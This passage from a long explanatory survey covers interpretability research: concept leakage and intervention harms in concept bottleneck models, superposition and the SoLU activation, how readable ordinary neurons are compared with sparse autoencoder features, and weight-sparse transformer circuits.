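- **Inter-concept leakage:** the score for one concept contains more information about another concept than the true concept does, so I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ).

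If the first species has a hooked beak and the second a straight one, the "red wing" score has both kinds of leakage, because it can also be used to predict the beak's shape.

Training favours leakage when the concepts omit something the answer depends on. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. The model may learn to encode any sign of spread in the aggressiveness score. A doctor who corrected that score would then unknowingly change the model's information about spread as well.

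Leakage is hard to measure because a network's scores can take any value, and researchers can only estimate how much information they contain. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together. They estimate leakage as the improvement from adding the scores. On artificial data, the estimates generally fell when the researchers put in less leakage, but they varied with the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible for a quantity of information. Parisini and colleagues report that their two measures are much better than earlier ones at predicting how models respond to interventions.

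### One concept that did the work of ten

The first clear evidence of leakage came within a year of the original paper. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained the knee X-ray model with only one concept at a time. They compared it with an "oracle", a model that received only the radiologists' true value for that concept. If the concept model uses only that concept to make its prediction, it shouldn't do much better than the oracle.

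| Model | Error with the tenth concept only | Error with all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, so the single score must have contained most of the information the model used to predict the arthritis grade. The same was true for each of the other nine concepts. The independent model stayed close to the oracle because its f was trained on true concept labels and so had not learned to use extra information hidden in the scores. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only kind that achieves the goals of concept models.

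The researchers also made saliency maps to see which parts of a photograph affected each concept score. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the entire bird, and for "leg colour" they missed the leg. The same problems appeared with independent training. The researchers cautioned that saliency maps may not suit concept models, so this evidence was weaker than the test with single concepts.

In the same year, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that f can use scores between 0 and 1 to get information about other concepts and about the answer. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 erases differences such as that between 0.99 and 0.90, but according to Makonnen and colleagues, Mahinpei's team found that rounding reduces this leakage without eliminating it.

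### Penalising everything except the concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards each concept score for encoding its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding other information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

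Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds the missing penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty grows as the score's logit moves away from 3 if the concept is true, or from −3 if it is false. Training also adds random noise to the logits. The scores 0.99 and 0.90 correspond to logits of about 4.6 and 2.2. The penalty would pull both towards 3, and the noise would mask any small difference that remained.

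To test the remedy, Almudévar and colleagues left some known facts about each image out of the concept list. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those facts the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts removed. In one dataset, the images show simple objects, and the task is to name the object's shape.

| Model | Leakage, simple objects | Accuracy, simple objects | Leakage, birds | Accuracy, birds |
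|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept model | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Minimal model, strongest penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The ordinary concept model predicted the shape almost perfectly from concepts that barely indicate it. When the penalty removed the leakage, accuracy fell by 75 points. Almudévar and colleagues argue that nobody should regret the lost accuracy, because it never came from the concepts.

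The remedy worked much less well on photographs. Nearly two-thirds of the leakage remained on the bird photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects, leakage fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%. The researchers acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely when images vary a lot.

Other designers have given the network more room for extra information. In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced concept embedding models, which compute two lists of numbers from the image for every concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". If the score for "red wing" is 0.9, the final layer receives

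0.9 × the "present" list + 0.1 × the "absent" list

During training, the software sets randomly chosen scores to their true values so that the model learns to respond to corrections. These models often match ordinary networks in accuracy. But with 112 concepts and a list of 16 numbers for each, the final layer uses 1,792 numbers while the user sees only 112 scores. Parisini and colleagues found that the extra information in the lists is the main reason for the models' performance.

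### Where does the accuracy on bird photographs come from?

The most thorough test of these models so far is *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026). The audit began with the labels. Each bird photograph in the original data had attribute labels from one online worker. Koh and colleagues considered these labels too noisy and replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every crow photograph got it, even one that showed only the head. Nearly all later work uses these species-level labels.

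The species-level labels agree with the workers' labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, and only 84% when the workers were certain. In almost two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker had seen an attribute that the species-level label marks as absent, which can happen when males and females look different. A network that predicted attributes from what each photograph shows should therefore match the species-level labels about 82% of the time, or perhaps somewhat more, since the workers also made mistakes. Concept models match them about 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the species and fill in its usual attributes.

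The researchers next tested how well the concepts could identify the species if a model predicted them perfectly. They gave three kinds of classifier the workers' labels for each photograph, and the best got the species right 37.5% of the time. Published concept models report 70% or more. The 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling, because the labels contain errors and a network may detect shades of colour that yes-or-no labels can't record, but the gap of more than 30 points still needs explaining.

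#### Information that goes around the scores

A concept embedding model's answer doesn't depend only on its concept scores, so a person who reads the scores misses some of the information the model uses. With species-level labels, one such model identified 76.9% of the birds, while a probe that received only its scores identified 69.7%. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. Probes on the model's hidden vectors recovered most of the missing accuracy in the first case and all of it in the second.

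Ordinary concept models had smaller gaps of 3.6 and 1.0 points. These gaps may only reflect a difference in training, because the models' final layer was trained together with the rest of the network and the probe was not.

#### Information inside the scores

Most of the unexplained accuracy remains even when every decision passes through the scores. To find its source, the audit compared networks that were trained only on the species-level concept labels and that differed in how much of the photograph each feature could depend on.

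| What each score can draw on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of a probe on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
| One patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| One patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| One patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Restricting the scores to patches of 33 pixels cut the probe's accuracy from 72% to 43%, close to what the true concepts support. Saralajew and colleagues infer that most of the information about species came from beyond a local patch. They caution that patch size may not account for the whole drop, because the patch-based networks also differ in design from the network in the first row.

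The first row also shows why the remedies from 2021 fail on this dataset. The scores were enough to identify the species of 72% of the birds, even though the network was trained only on concepts, as g is in independent training. Rounding the scores to yes or no made no difference. This happens because the concepts are labelled by species, so each species has its own pattern of 112 answers, and a network can predict that pattern most easily by recognising the species.

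Researchers can't detect this problem with the usual definition of leakage if they use the species-level labels as the true concepts. Together, those labels already identify the species exactly, so the scores can't contain more information about it. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the bird concepts complete by construction and the audit calls them incomplete, but both are right, because the labels assigned to a species are complete and what people can see in a photograph is not.

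In the audit, training the 33-pixel network jointly on concepts and species made the problem worse. The probe's accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. In a separate experiment on an ordinary concept model, the overall size of the numbers in the latent representation also carried information about the species. Large numbers raised many concept scores at once, regardless of the bird's attributes.

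#### Looking at the head to judge the tail

If a network scores the concept "yellow wing" from a single image patch, anyone can check whether that patch is on the wing. Saralajew and colleagues counted how often a concept's highest-scoring patch fell within about 34 pixels of the right body part, in images 224 pixels wide.

| Body part | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on labels for each photograph |
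|---|---|---|
| Head | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the network often predicted features of the wings, body and tail from the head, which is the best guide to the species. Labels for each photograph reduced this but didn't end it. In 2024, *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* argued that earlier failures on the bird data might come from its labels, and that researchers shouldn't assume concept models can't learn to use the right parts of an image. The audit partly supports this, although the network did poorly on legs and tails with both kinds of label.

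In the final test, which works for any model, the researchers blurred the body part that a concept refers to and checked whether the concept's score fell. In the 33-pixel network, scores fell by an average of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, much more than with a blur in a random place. In the concept embedding model, they fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than with a random blur. Yet blurring the part changed that model's choice of species 19.4% of the time. A user looking for the reason for the change would have found almost the same concept scores as before.

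The two models differ in design and in how the software cropped the photographs, so these figures are better evidence about each model than about how the two compare. The audit also covers only one dataset, with unusually poor labels. The knee X-rays have separate labels for each image, so a concept model trained on them is less likely to infer its concepts from the answer. But the bird data are the standard test for concept models and provide much of the evidence that such models can be both accurate and readable.

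On those data, ordinary concept models do decide through their scores, but the scores often reflect the species more than the attribute they are named after. Concept embedding models don't decide entirely through their scores.

### Is some leakage worth having?

In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga challenged the assumption that leakage is always a defect. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate however well it is trained. For example, it can't reliably identify reptiles if the list omits "scales". People generally won't accept a large loss of accuracy for interpretability, so the missing information has to reach the answer by another route. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argued that designers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it.

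Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the extra information includes everything in the image that helps to predict the answer and isn't in the concepts.
- **Localisation:** the information about each concept sits in the part of the model that an intervention changes.

A simple addition to training encourages both. The software sets every concept to its true value, then penalises the model for mistakes in predicting the answer.

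The main experiment used only 22 of the bird concepts. A hybrid model, which had scores for these 22 concepts plus 500 unlabelled numbers that could carry any useful information, identified 73.3% of the birds. An independently trained model with only the 22 scores identified 47.6%. The hybrid model's concept scores were about as accurate, and it gained more from interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as between two training runs of the independent model. Without the extra penalty, only 2.0 were the same.

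Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that it is unclear in what sense the hybrid is less interpretable. Critics who say that leakage harms interpretability rarely define the term, so their claim is "unfalsifiable". If both models can explain their answers only in part, it seems reasonable to use the more accurate one.

The complaint about vague criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the more specific claims. Researchers can use a probe to test a developer's claim that a model's answer follows from its displayed scores, and they can blur the wing to test the claim that "yellow wing" refers to the wing. The audit ran both tests, and the concept embedding model did badly on both.

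The comparison of weights can also mislead. Suppose the five largest weights in the hybrid, all on named concepts, are 1.0 each, and the 500 unlabelled numbers have weights of 0.05 each. If all these inputs are equally active, the five concepts contribute 5 to the score and the unlabelled numbers contribute 25. A list of the largest weights would not show this, but a figure for coverage would.

The two models' explanations are also partial in different ways. The 22-concept model's concept scores fully determine its answers, so anyone can redo its final step, but it is often wrong because the concepts don't fully determine the species. The hybrid is right more often, but a reader can't reconstruct its answer from the concepts.

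Another of the experiments shows why a good response to interventions is weak evidence of readability. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 neurons in an ordinary network and trained it to predict well when those neurons were set to the true concept values. The training did not require the neurons to predict the concepts on their own. The network still learned to use the interventions, and its neurons came to track the concepts, but only moderately well, with an average AUC of 0.81.

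The defence is strongest for hybrids, where the extra information has its own channel. Users can see that the channel exists, and developers can measure how much of the answer depends on it. Leakage inside a named score is worse, because the name then misleads people. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction, accepting that extra information about the answer can be useful if well controlled but considering leakage between concepts always undesirable.

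Even when leakage is benign by this definition, a concept score may not be based on the right evidence. Both conditions concern how much information each part of the model contains, not where in the image it came from. A network could meet them by recognising the species from the head and inferring the wing colour from the species. The audit accepts that some leakage can be harmless, but recommends that developers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before they credit it to the concepts.

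### When a true correction makes the answer worse

The defence also relies on interventions continuing to work. But in October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that correcting a concept can do harm even in a model with benign leakage. However closely a model must meet the sufficiency condition, they can construct a case where localisation holds exactly and a true correction still increases the error by any amount they choose.

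An example from the bank shows how this could happen. Suppose the bank's concept model adds an unlabelled number to its points. The model tends to miss the debts of self-employed applicants, and the unlabelled number has learned to compensate. One such applicant has heavy debts, worth 2 points, and a short history, worth 1. The correct total is 3, so he should get the loan. The model scores his "heavy debt" at only 0.2, but the unlabelled number adds 1.6:

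2 × 0.2 + 1 × 1 + 1.6 = 3.0

A loan officer then notices the heavy debts and corrects the score to 1:

2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1.6 = 4.6

The bank now refuses him because the model counted most of his debt twice. The officer's correction was accurate, but it changed the concept without changing the number that compensated for it.

The penalty Espinosa Zarlenga proposed covers only the case where every concept is correct. In practice, a person with 112 scores to check will correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore trained hybrid models on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. They checked whether the average error ever rose above its level before the first correction.

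| Training | Orders with a harmful stage | Average largest harm along the way |
|---|---|---|
| With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty | 91.2% | 0.0054 |
| With a second penalty for corrections that increase the error | 51.4% | 0.0004 |

With the first penalty alone, the models did slightly better once every concept was correct, but in nearly every order of correction they did worse at some point than at the start. Adding the second penalty made these drops rarer and much smaller, and accuracy barely fell, staying at about 78%.

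The harm was small even without the second penalty. Any increase in average error counted as harmful, so the 91.2% figure measures how common harm was, not how serious. But an average over thousands of photographs can hide larger harm in particular cases, like that of the self-employed applicant. Harm was more common when the concepts left out more of what the answer depended on, which is also when Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage most necessary.

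Verghese and colleagues chose the order of corrections at random, whereas a doctor would probably start with the concepts that look most wrong or matter most. A hospital that wants its doctors to correct a concept model would need to test it on the corrections they are likely to make.

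## Did a new activation function make language-model neurons readable?

A concept bottleneck model needs a list of concepts before training starts, and nobody can write such a list for everything a language model handles. It would help if each neuron already stood for one thing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tried to achieve this by changing the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's summed input into its activation. In *Softmax Linear Units*, they reported that many more neurons then looked readable, with almost no loss of performance. They also found signs that the new function had hidden the unreadable features rather than removed them.

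### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Someone who sees only its activation can't tell which of the four the model is reading.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is Korean". If every feature had its own neuron, a layer of 512 neurons could represent only 512 features. But a feature can also be a pattern of activations across many neurons, and a layer can hold far more than 512 patterns if they can overlap a little.

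*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a small network that had to represent five features, some more important than others, using only two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

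Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72° apart. If one feature is present with a strength of 1, a reading along either neighbouring arrow gives cos 72° = 0.31, and a reading along either of the other two gives cos 144° = −0.81, although none of those four features is present. These false readings are called interference. An activation function that turns negative numbers into zero removes the −0.81, and subtracting a small constant beforehand removes the 0.31 as well. Interference becomes a real problem only when several features occur together. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, any two occur together only 1% of the time.

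If the first arrow lies along a neuron's axis, that neuron has an activation of 1 when the first feature is present and 0.31 when either neighbour is, so it is polysemantic. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and the number of directions that can be nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

The toy network shows that superposition can occur, but not how common it is in practice. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for more than 100 features in seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). It found that many early-layer neurons were in superposition, each responding to a large set of unrelated word sequences.

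### Making neurons compete

Many language models used an activation function called GeLU, which is approximately

GeLU(x) = x × sigmoid(1.7x)

where x is a neuron's total and the sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1. Each neuron's activation depends only on its own total. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with softmax, which raises e to the power of each total in the layer and divides by the sum of the results, giving every neuron a share. The shares add up to 1. They called the new function a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

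SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

A neuron with a large total now gets most of the share. A pattern spread over many neurons shrinks, because none of them gets a large share. Elhage and colleagues therefore hoped that training would put features in single neurons. The table compares two inputs to a layer of four neurons.

| | Spread over four neurons | Concentrated in one |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
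| Activations with GeLU | (0.85, −0.15, 0.85, −0.15) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) |
| Softmax shares | (0.44, 0.06, 0.44, 0.06) | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) |
| Activations with SoLU | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |

SoLU leaves the concentrated input almost unchanged and cuts the largest values in the spread-out one by more than half.

In early experiments, SoLU made neurons look much more readable, but performance suffered. A SoLU model did only as well as an ordinary model 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, since a network that can't spread features across neurons can represent fewer of them.

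### How LayerNorm undid the suppression

Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a standard operation called LayerNorm after SoLU. *Layer Normalization* (2016) had introduced it to make training easier. As *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) sets it out, LayerNorm subtracts the average of a layer's values from each value and divides by their standard deviation:

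LN(x) = gain × (x − mean) / standard deviation + bias

Training sets the gain and the bias, but this example uses a gain of 1 and a bias of 0 for simplicity. The spread-out input's SoLU activations, (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), have a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the original input, (1, −1, 1, −1), so LayerNorm has completely reversed the shrinking.

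For the concentrated input, LayerNorm turns the activations (3.79, 0, 0, 0) into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). It also raises the first neuron's activation for the spread-out input from 12% to 58% of its activation for the concentrated one.

With LayerNorm in place, SoLU models performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger. The models compared ranged from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia, with no overall trend across tests. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%.

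Elhage and colleagues had added LayerNorm because they thought it might help with the scale of the activations. They came to believe that it worked at least partly by letting superposition be "smuggled through" in small activations. Their algebra points the same way. Multiplying every value in a layer by the same number makes no difference to the result of LayerNorm, so the sum that softmax divides by cancels out:

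LN(x × softmax(x)) = LN(x × eˣ)

The rest of the network would therefore behave the same without the division. But the division makes spread-out patterns look small, and the researchers studied the activations before LayerNorm.

The exponential still affects the network. When the spread-out and concentrated patterns occur together, the totals are (5, −1, 1, −1). After SoLU and LayerNorm, the result is (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58), almost the same as for the concentrated input alone. Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU creates two tiers of features, in which the spread-out features have a large effect only when no feature with its own neuron is present.

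### The study of 660 neurons

Elhage and colleagues tested whether SoLU made neurons more readable by comparing SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes. At each size, they drew 60 random neurons from each model. Three of the researchers judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages that activated it strongly, with the activations highlighted. They had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule, such as "the word apple" or "phrases about music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations, and marked the neuron interpretable if it did.

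| Model size | Ordinary neurons marked interpretable | SoLU neurons marked interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers (four sizes) | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

They also judged 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, which brought the total to 660. That model scored about halfway between the other two, so the extra LayerNorm may have produced part of the gain.

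The gain in the smaller models is unlikely to be due to chance. With 240 neurons of each kind, a 95% confidence interval for the 25-point difference runs from about 16 to 34 points. At 64 layers, the percentages represent 20 and 25 neurons out of 60. The interval there runs from about 9 points in favour of the ordinary model to about 26 points in favour of SoLU, so the data are compatible with no benefit and with one as large as in the smaller models. This sample is too small to establish the sharp transition that Elhage and colleagues describe at around 50 billion parameters.

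If the benefit did shrink, the paper gives two possible reasons. Neurons in larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated for people to identify in two minutes, or something about training very deep networks may weaken SoLU's effect. Either would matter for a method meant for the largest models.

The three judges also disagreed about how much SoLU helped. All three marked about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable, but two marked about 40% of ordinary neurons and the third marked about 20%. The third judge was less willing to ignore weak activations. This may have favoured SoLU unfairly, because the judges saw activations after SoLU had shrunk the weak ones but before LayerNorm.

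### The "left" and "right" neuron

If LayerNorm restores hidden features, they should show up in a neuron's weaker activations. Elhage and colleagues therefore collected texts that activated neurons at every strength, and compared the activations before and after LayerNorm. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in phrases about body parts. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm than before.

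The later layers receive the neuron's values after LayerNorm. Someone who studied the neuron only before that step would conclude that it stood for "left" and "right" and miss the other information it sent to the rest of the network. The researcher knew which examples were which while sorting them, so bias may have affected the result, though the team thought the difference was too striking to doubt. The result also came from a single neuron, but the team had the same impression after looking at a variety of others.

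The finding undermines the study of 660 neurons, whose judges saw only strong activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about this measure. They had hoped that a neuron that represented one thing when strongly active would usually do so at other times. Further experiments made them doubt this, particularly for models designed to have clean strong activations. They now consider the measure "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments" that aim to give each neuron a single meaning.

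*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) had already shown that a neuron's strongest activations can suggest a convincing but wrong label if researchers check only one collection of text. One neuron in the language model BERT seemed to stand for song titles, judging by its strongest activations in one collection of sentences, but its strongest activations in sentences from Wikipedia had nothing to do with song titles.

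SoLU therefore failed the most important test of a neuron's label, which is whether the label still fits when the neuron activates weakly. The narrower claim that people can quickly find a plausible label for more of the neurons still holds, at least for the smaller models.

### Was it still a gain?

Elhage and colleagues called SoLU a "double-edged sword" but considered it an improvement overall. They had made almost no progress in understanding the first feed-forward layer of any language model, but in SoLU models they quickly found neurons there that they could describe. One responded to the word "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans, and none of them responded to the English word. In the middle layers, one neuron responded to numbers only when they were counts of people.

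Some of these descriptions had supporting evidence beyond the text that strongly activated the neurons. In a one-layer model, a neuron affects the output only by raising or lowering the logits of possible next tokens, and researchers can calculate these effects. One neuron seemed to respond to base64, a way of encoding data as a jumble of letters and digits. It raised the logits of strings of jumbled upper- and lower-case letters and lowered those of English words, as expected if the description was right. This is good evidence about what the neuron does when it is active, but not good evidence that it is active only on base64.

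SoLU may have made the remaining features harder to find. In an ordinary model, a researcher can at least see that a neuron responds to a confusing mixture of things. Elhage and colleagues warned that someone who looked only at SoLU activations could miss the hidden features and form "a false sense that one understands all the features". A partial view is still useful to a researcher who wants examples of what language models represent, but an auditor who needs to rule out other features would be worse off with SoLU.

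The model's performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out activation patterns and recovered when LayerNorm allowed them again. Elhage and colleagues took this as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition over other explanations of polysemantic neurons.

### One active neuron can still mean two things

Anthropic's researchers later tried stronger constraints, and even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because a feature can't be a pattern over several neurons if only one is active. But Bricken and colleagues report that the neurons were still polysemantic.

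They explain why with a toy model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Four kinds of text, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and each has its own correct next token. Training tries to minimise the model's loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

- If the neuron comes on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty, for a loss of 0. For the other three it has to divide the probability equally, for a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. The average loss is ¾ × 1.10 = 0.82.
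- If the neuron comes on for both A and B, the model always narrows the answer down to two tokens. The loss is always ln 2, or 0.69.

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The toy model could give every kind of text its own neuron if it had more neurons, so the argument applies only when a model has more useful features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues think language models have more useful features than neurons. They concluded that changing the architecture could not produce a language model in which every neuron has one meaning.

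Anthropic's team then moved from designing a readable network to explaining a trained one. They turned to dictionary learning, which looks for a model's features without changing the model. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct the model's activations from a few features at a time. It minimises squared error instead of −ln(p). In the toy example, the squared error is 0.5 whether the neuron has one meaning or two, so training no longer favours two.

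*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests instead that constraining only one part of a network may not remove the incentive to compress features. It gives this as a reason to constrain the whole network, as weight-sparse training does by removing most of the connections.

Architecture appears to affect how many meanings a neuron has, even when it is designed for another purpose. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to only a few of many small feed-forward networks (the experts). Developers use this design to save computation. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in these models were significantly less polysemantic than neurons in models without a router, perhaps because each expert processes only a limited range of text.

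### How readable were ordinary neurons all along?

Researchers developed both SoLU and dictionary learning in the belief that ordinary neurons were a poor unit for understanding a model. Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged part of that belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026). They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do".

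They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-ranked ones and fixed all the others at their average activations. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to reproduce the preference almost perfectly, and fixing only those 200 removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features had to be about as large to do equally well.

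Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had used the feed-forward component's output, where every number already mixes contributions from thousands of neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap.

A small circuit isn't necessarily readable. Arora and colleagues showed that few neurons matter for this task, but each of those neurons may have more than one meaning. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they traced how the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, they found 257 important neurons and selected 23 whose descriptions were particularly meaningful.

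Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, had compared readability more directly. In one automated test, a language model describes a feature from examples and then predicts where else it will be active. For the model Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder features scored 0.78, and ordinary neurons scored 0.77 when the researchers counted only the ten most active at each token. But neurons in an untrained network with random weights scored 0.68, so even the best scores are not far above what meaningless neurons can achieve. The two kinds of feature were about equally readable largely because most of both were unreadable. One of the researchers examined 50 of each without knowing their source and found no clear pattern in 36 of the ordinary neurons and 35 of the sparse autoencoder features.

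The problem with weak activations also applies to ordinary neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared them with the features of transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate a whole feed-forward layer. Neurons were about as easy to tell apart as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder across the full range.

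Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features were copies of single neurons. In the later layers of most models, these copies accounted for roughly half of all feature activations. When they retrained a transcoder from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared were copies of neurons. But in one test, transcoders had features for 76% of the two-word phrases, while almost no neuron in the same model responded to the right phrase.

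Given these results, a claim to have made a model more readable needs evidence that the new features do better than a well-chosen set of neurons, not just that they look clean. Arora and colleagues want every new dictionary-learning method compared with the model's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend counting only the 64 or so most active neurons and treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. The SoLU study compared its neurons with ordinary ones, but only at their strongest activations, where ordinary neurons in recent models also look fairly clean.

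*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest search so far for readable groups of neurons. The researchers ran ten million pieces of text through Llama 3.1 8B and looked for neurons that repeatedly mattered together. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel sound after "an". On average, the model gave its preferred next word a probability of 0.57, and switching off the six neurons changed this by 0.42. Switching off all the other neurons in those layers, which contain 86,016 in total, except four that are nearly always active, changed it by only 0.08. Switching off any one of the six did almost nothing, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed the group.

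Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups of neurons for tasks such as adding numbers and closing brackets. But on new text, groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in only 10.3% of cases, and the contributions of twelve or more layers in only 3.3%. In the remaining cases, the model may use too many neurons for any small group to be enough, or the search may have missed the right group.

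## Do weight-sparse transformers show the computation they really perform?

SoLU changed how neurons become active but not the connections between them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted those connections by training language models with nearly all the weights held at zero. Each neuron in these models connects to only a few others, compared with thousands in an ordinary transformer. The researchers expected this to discourage the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

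### Cutting a model down to one task

The models were small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, the software set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero. It kept gradually fewer weights over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had only about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

Even a model like this is too large to read from end to end, so Gao and colleagues looked for the parts that perform one narrow task at a time. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. They then pruned the trained model separately for each task. The software gives each of the model's smallest parts, called nodes, an on-off switch. A node might be a single neuron. When a node is off, its activation stays fixed at its average over the training data. The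 software looks for the switch settings that minimise

error on the task + k × number of nodes left on

where k is the price of keeping a node. The researchers wanted the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They measured a circuit's size mainly by its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes.

### How one circuit closes a string

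A Python string has to close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

1. Two neurons near the start of the model respond to the opening mark. One signals that there is a mark of either kind. The other gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
2. A later attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

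In the second step, the head computes a query from the last token. For each token in the text, it also computes a key from the first neuron and a value from the second. It multiplies the query by each key, turns the products into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to average the values. The example below uses invented numbers and a query of 5.

| | `print` | `("` | `hello` |
|---|---|---|---|
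| Key: is this an opening mark? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Query × key | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.007 | 0.987 | 0.007 |
| Value: which kind of mark? | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The weighted average is 0.987, which favours a closing double mark. If the string had opened with a single mark, the value would have been −1 and the average −0.987, which would favour a closing single mark.

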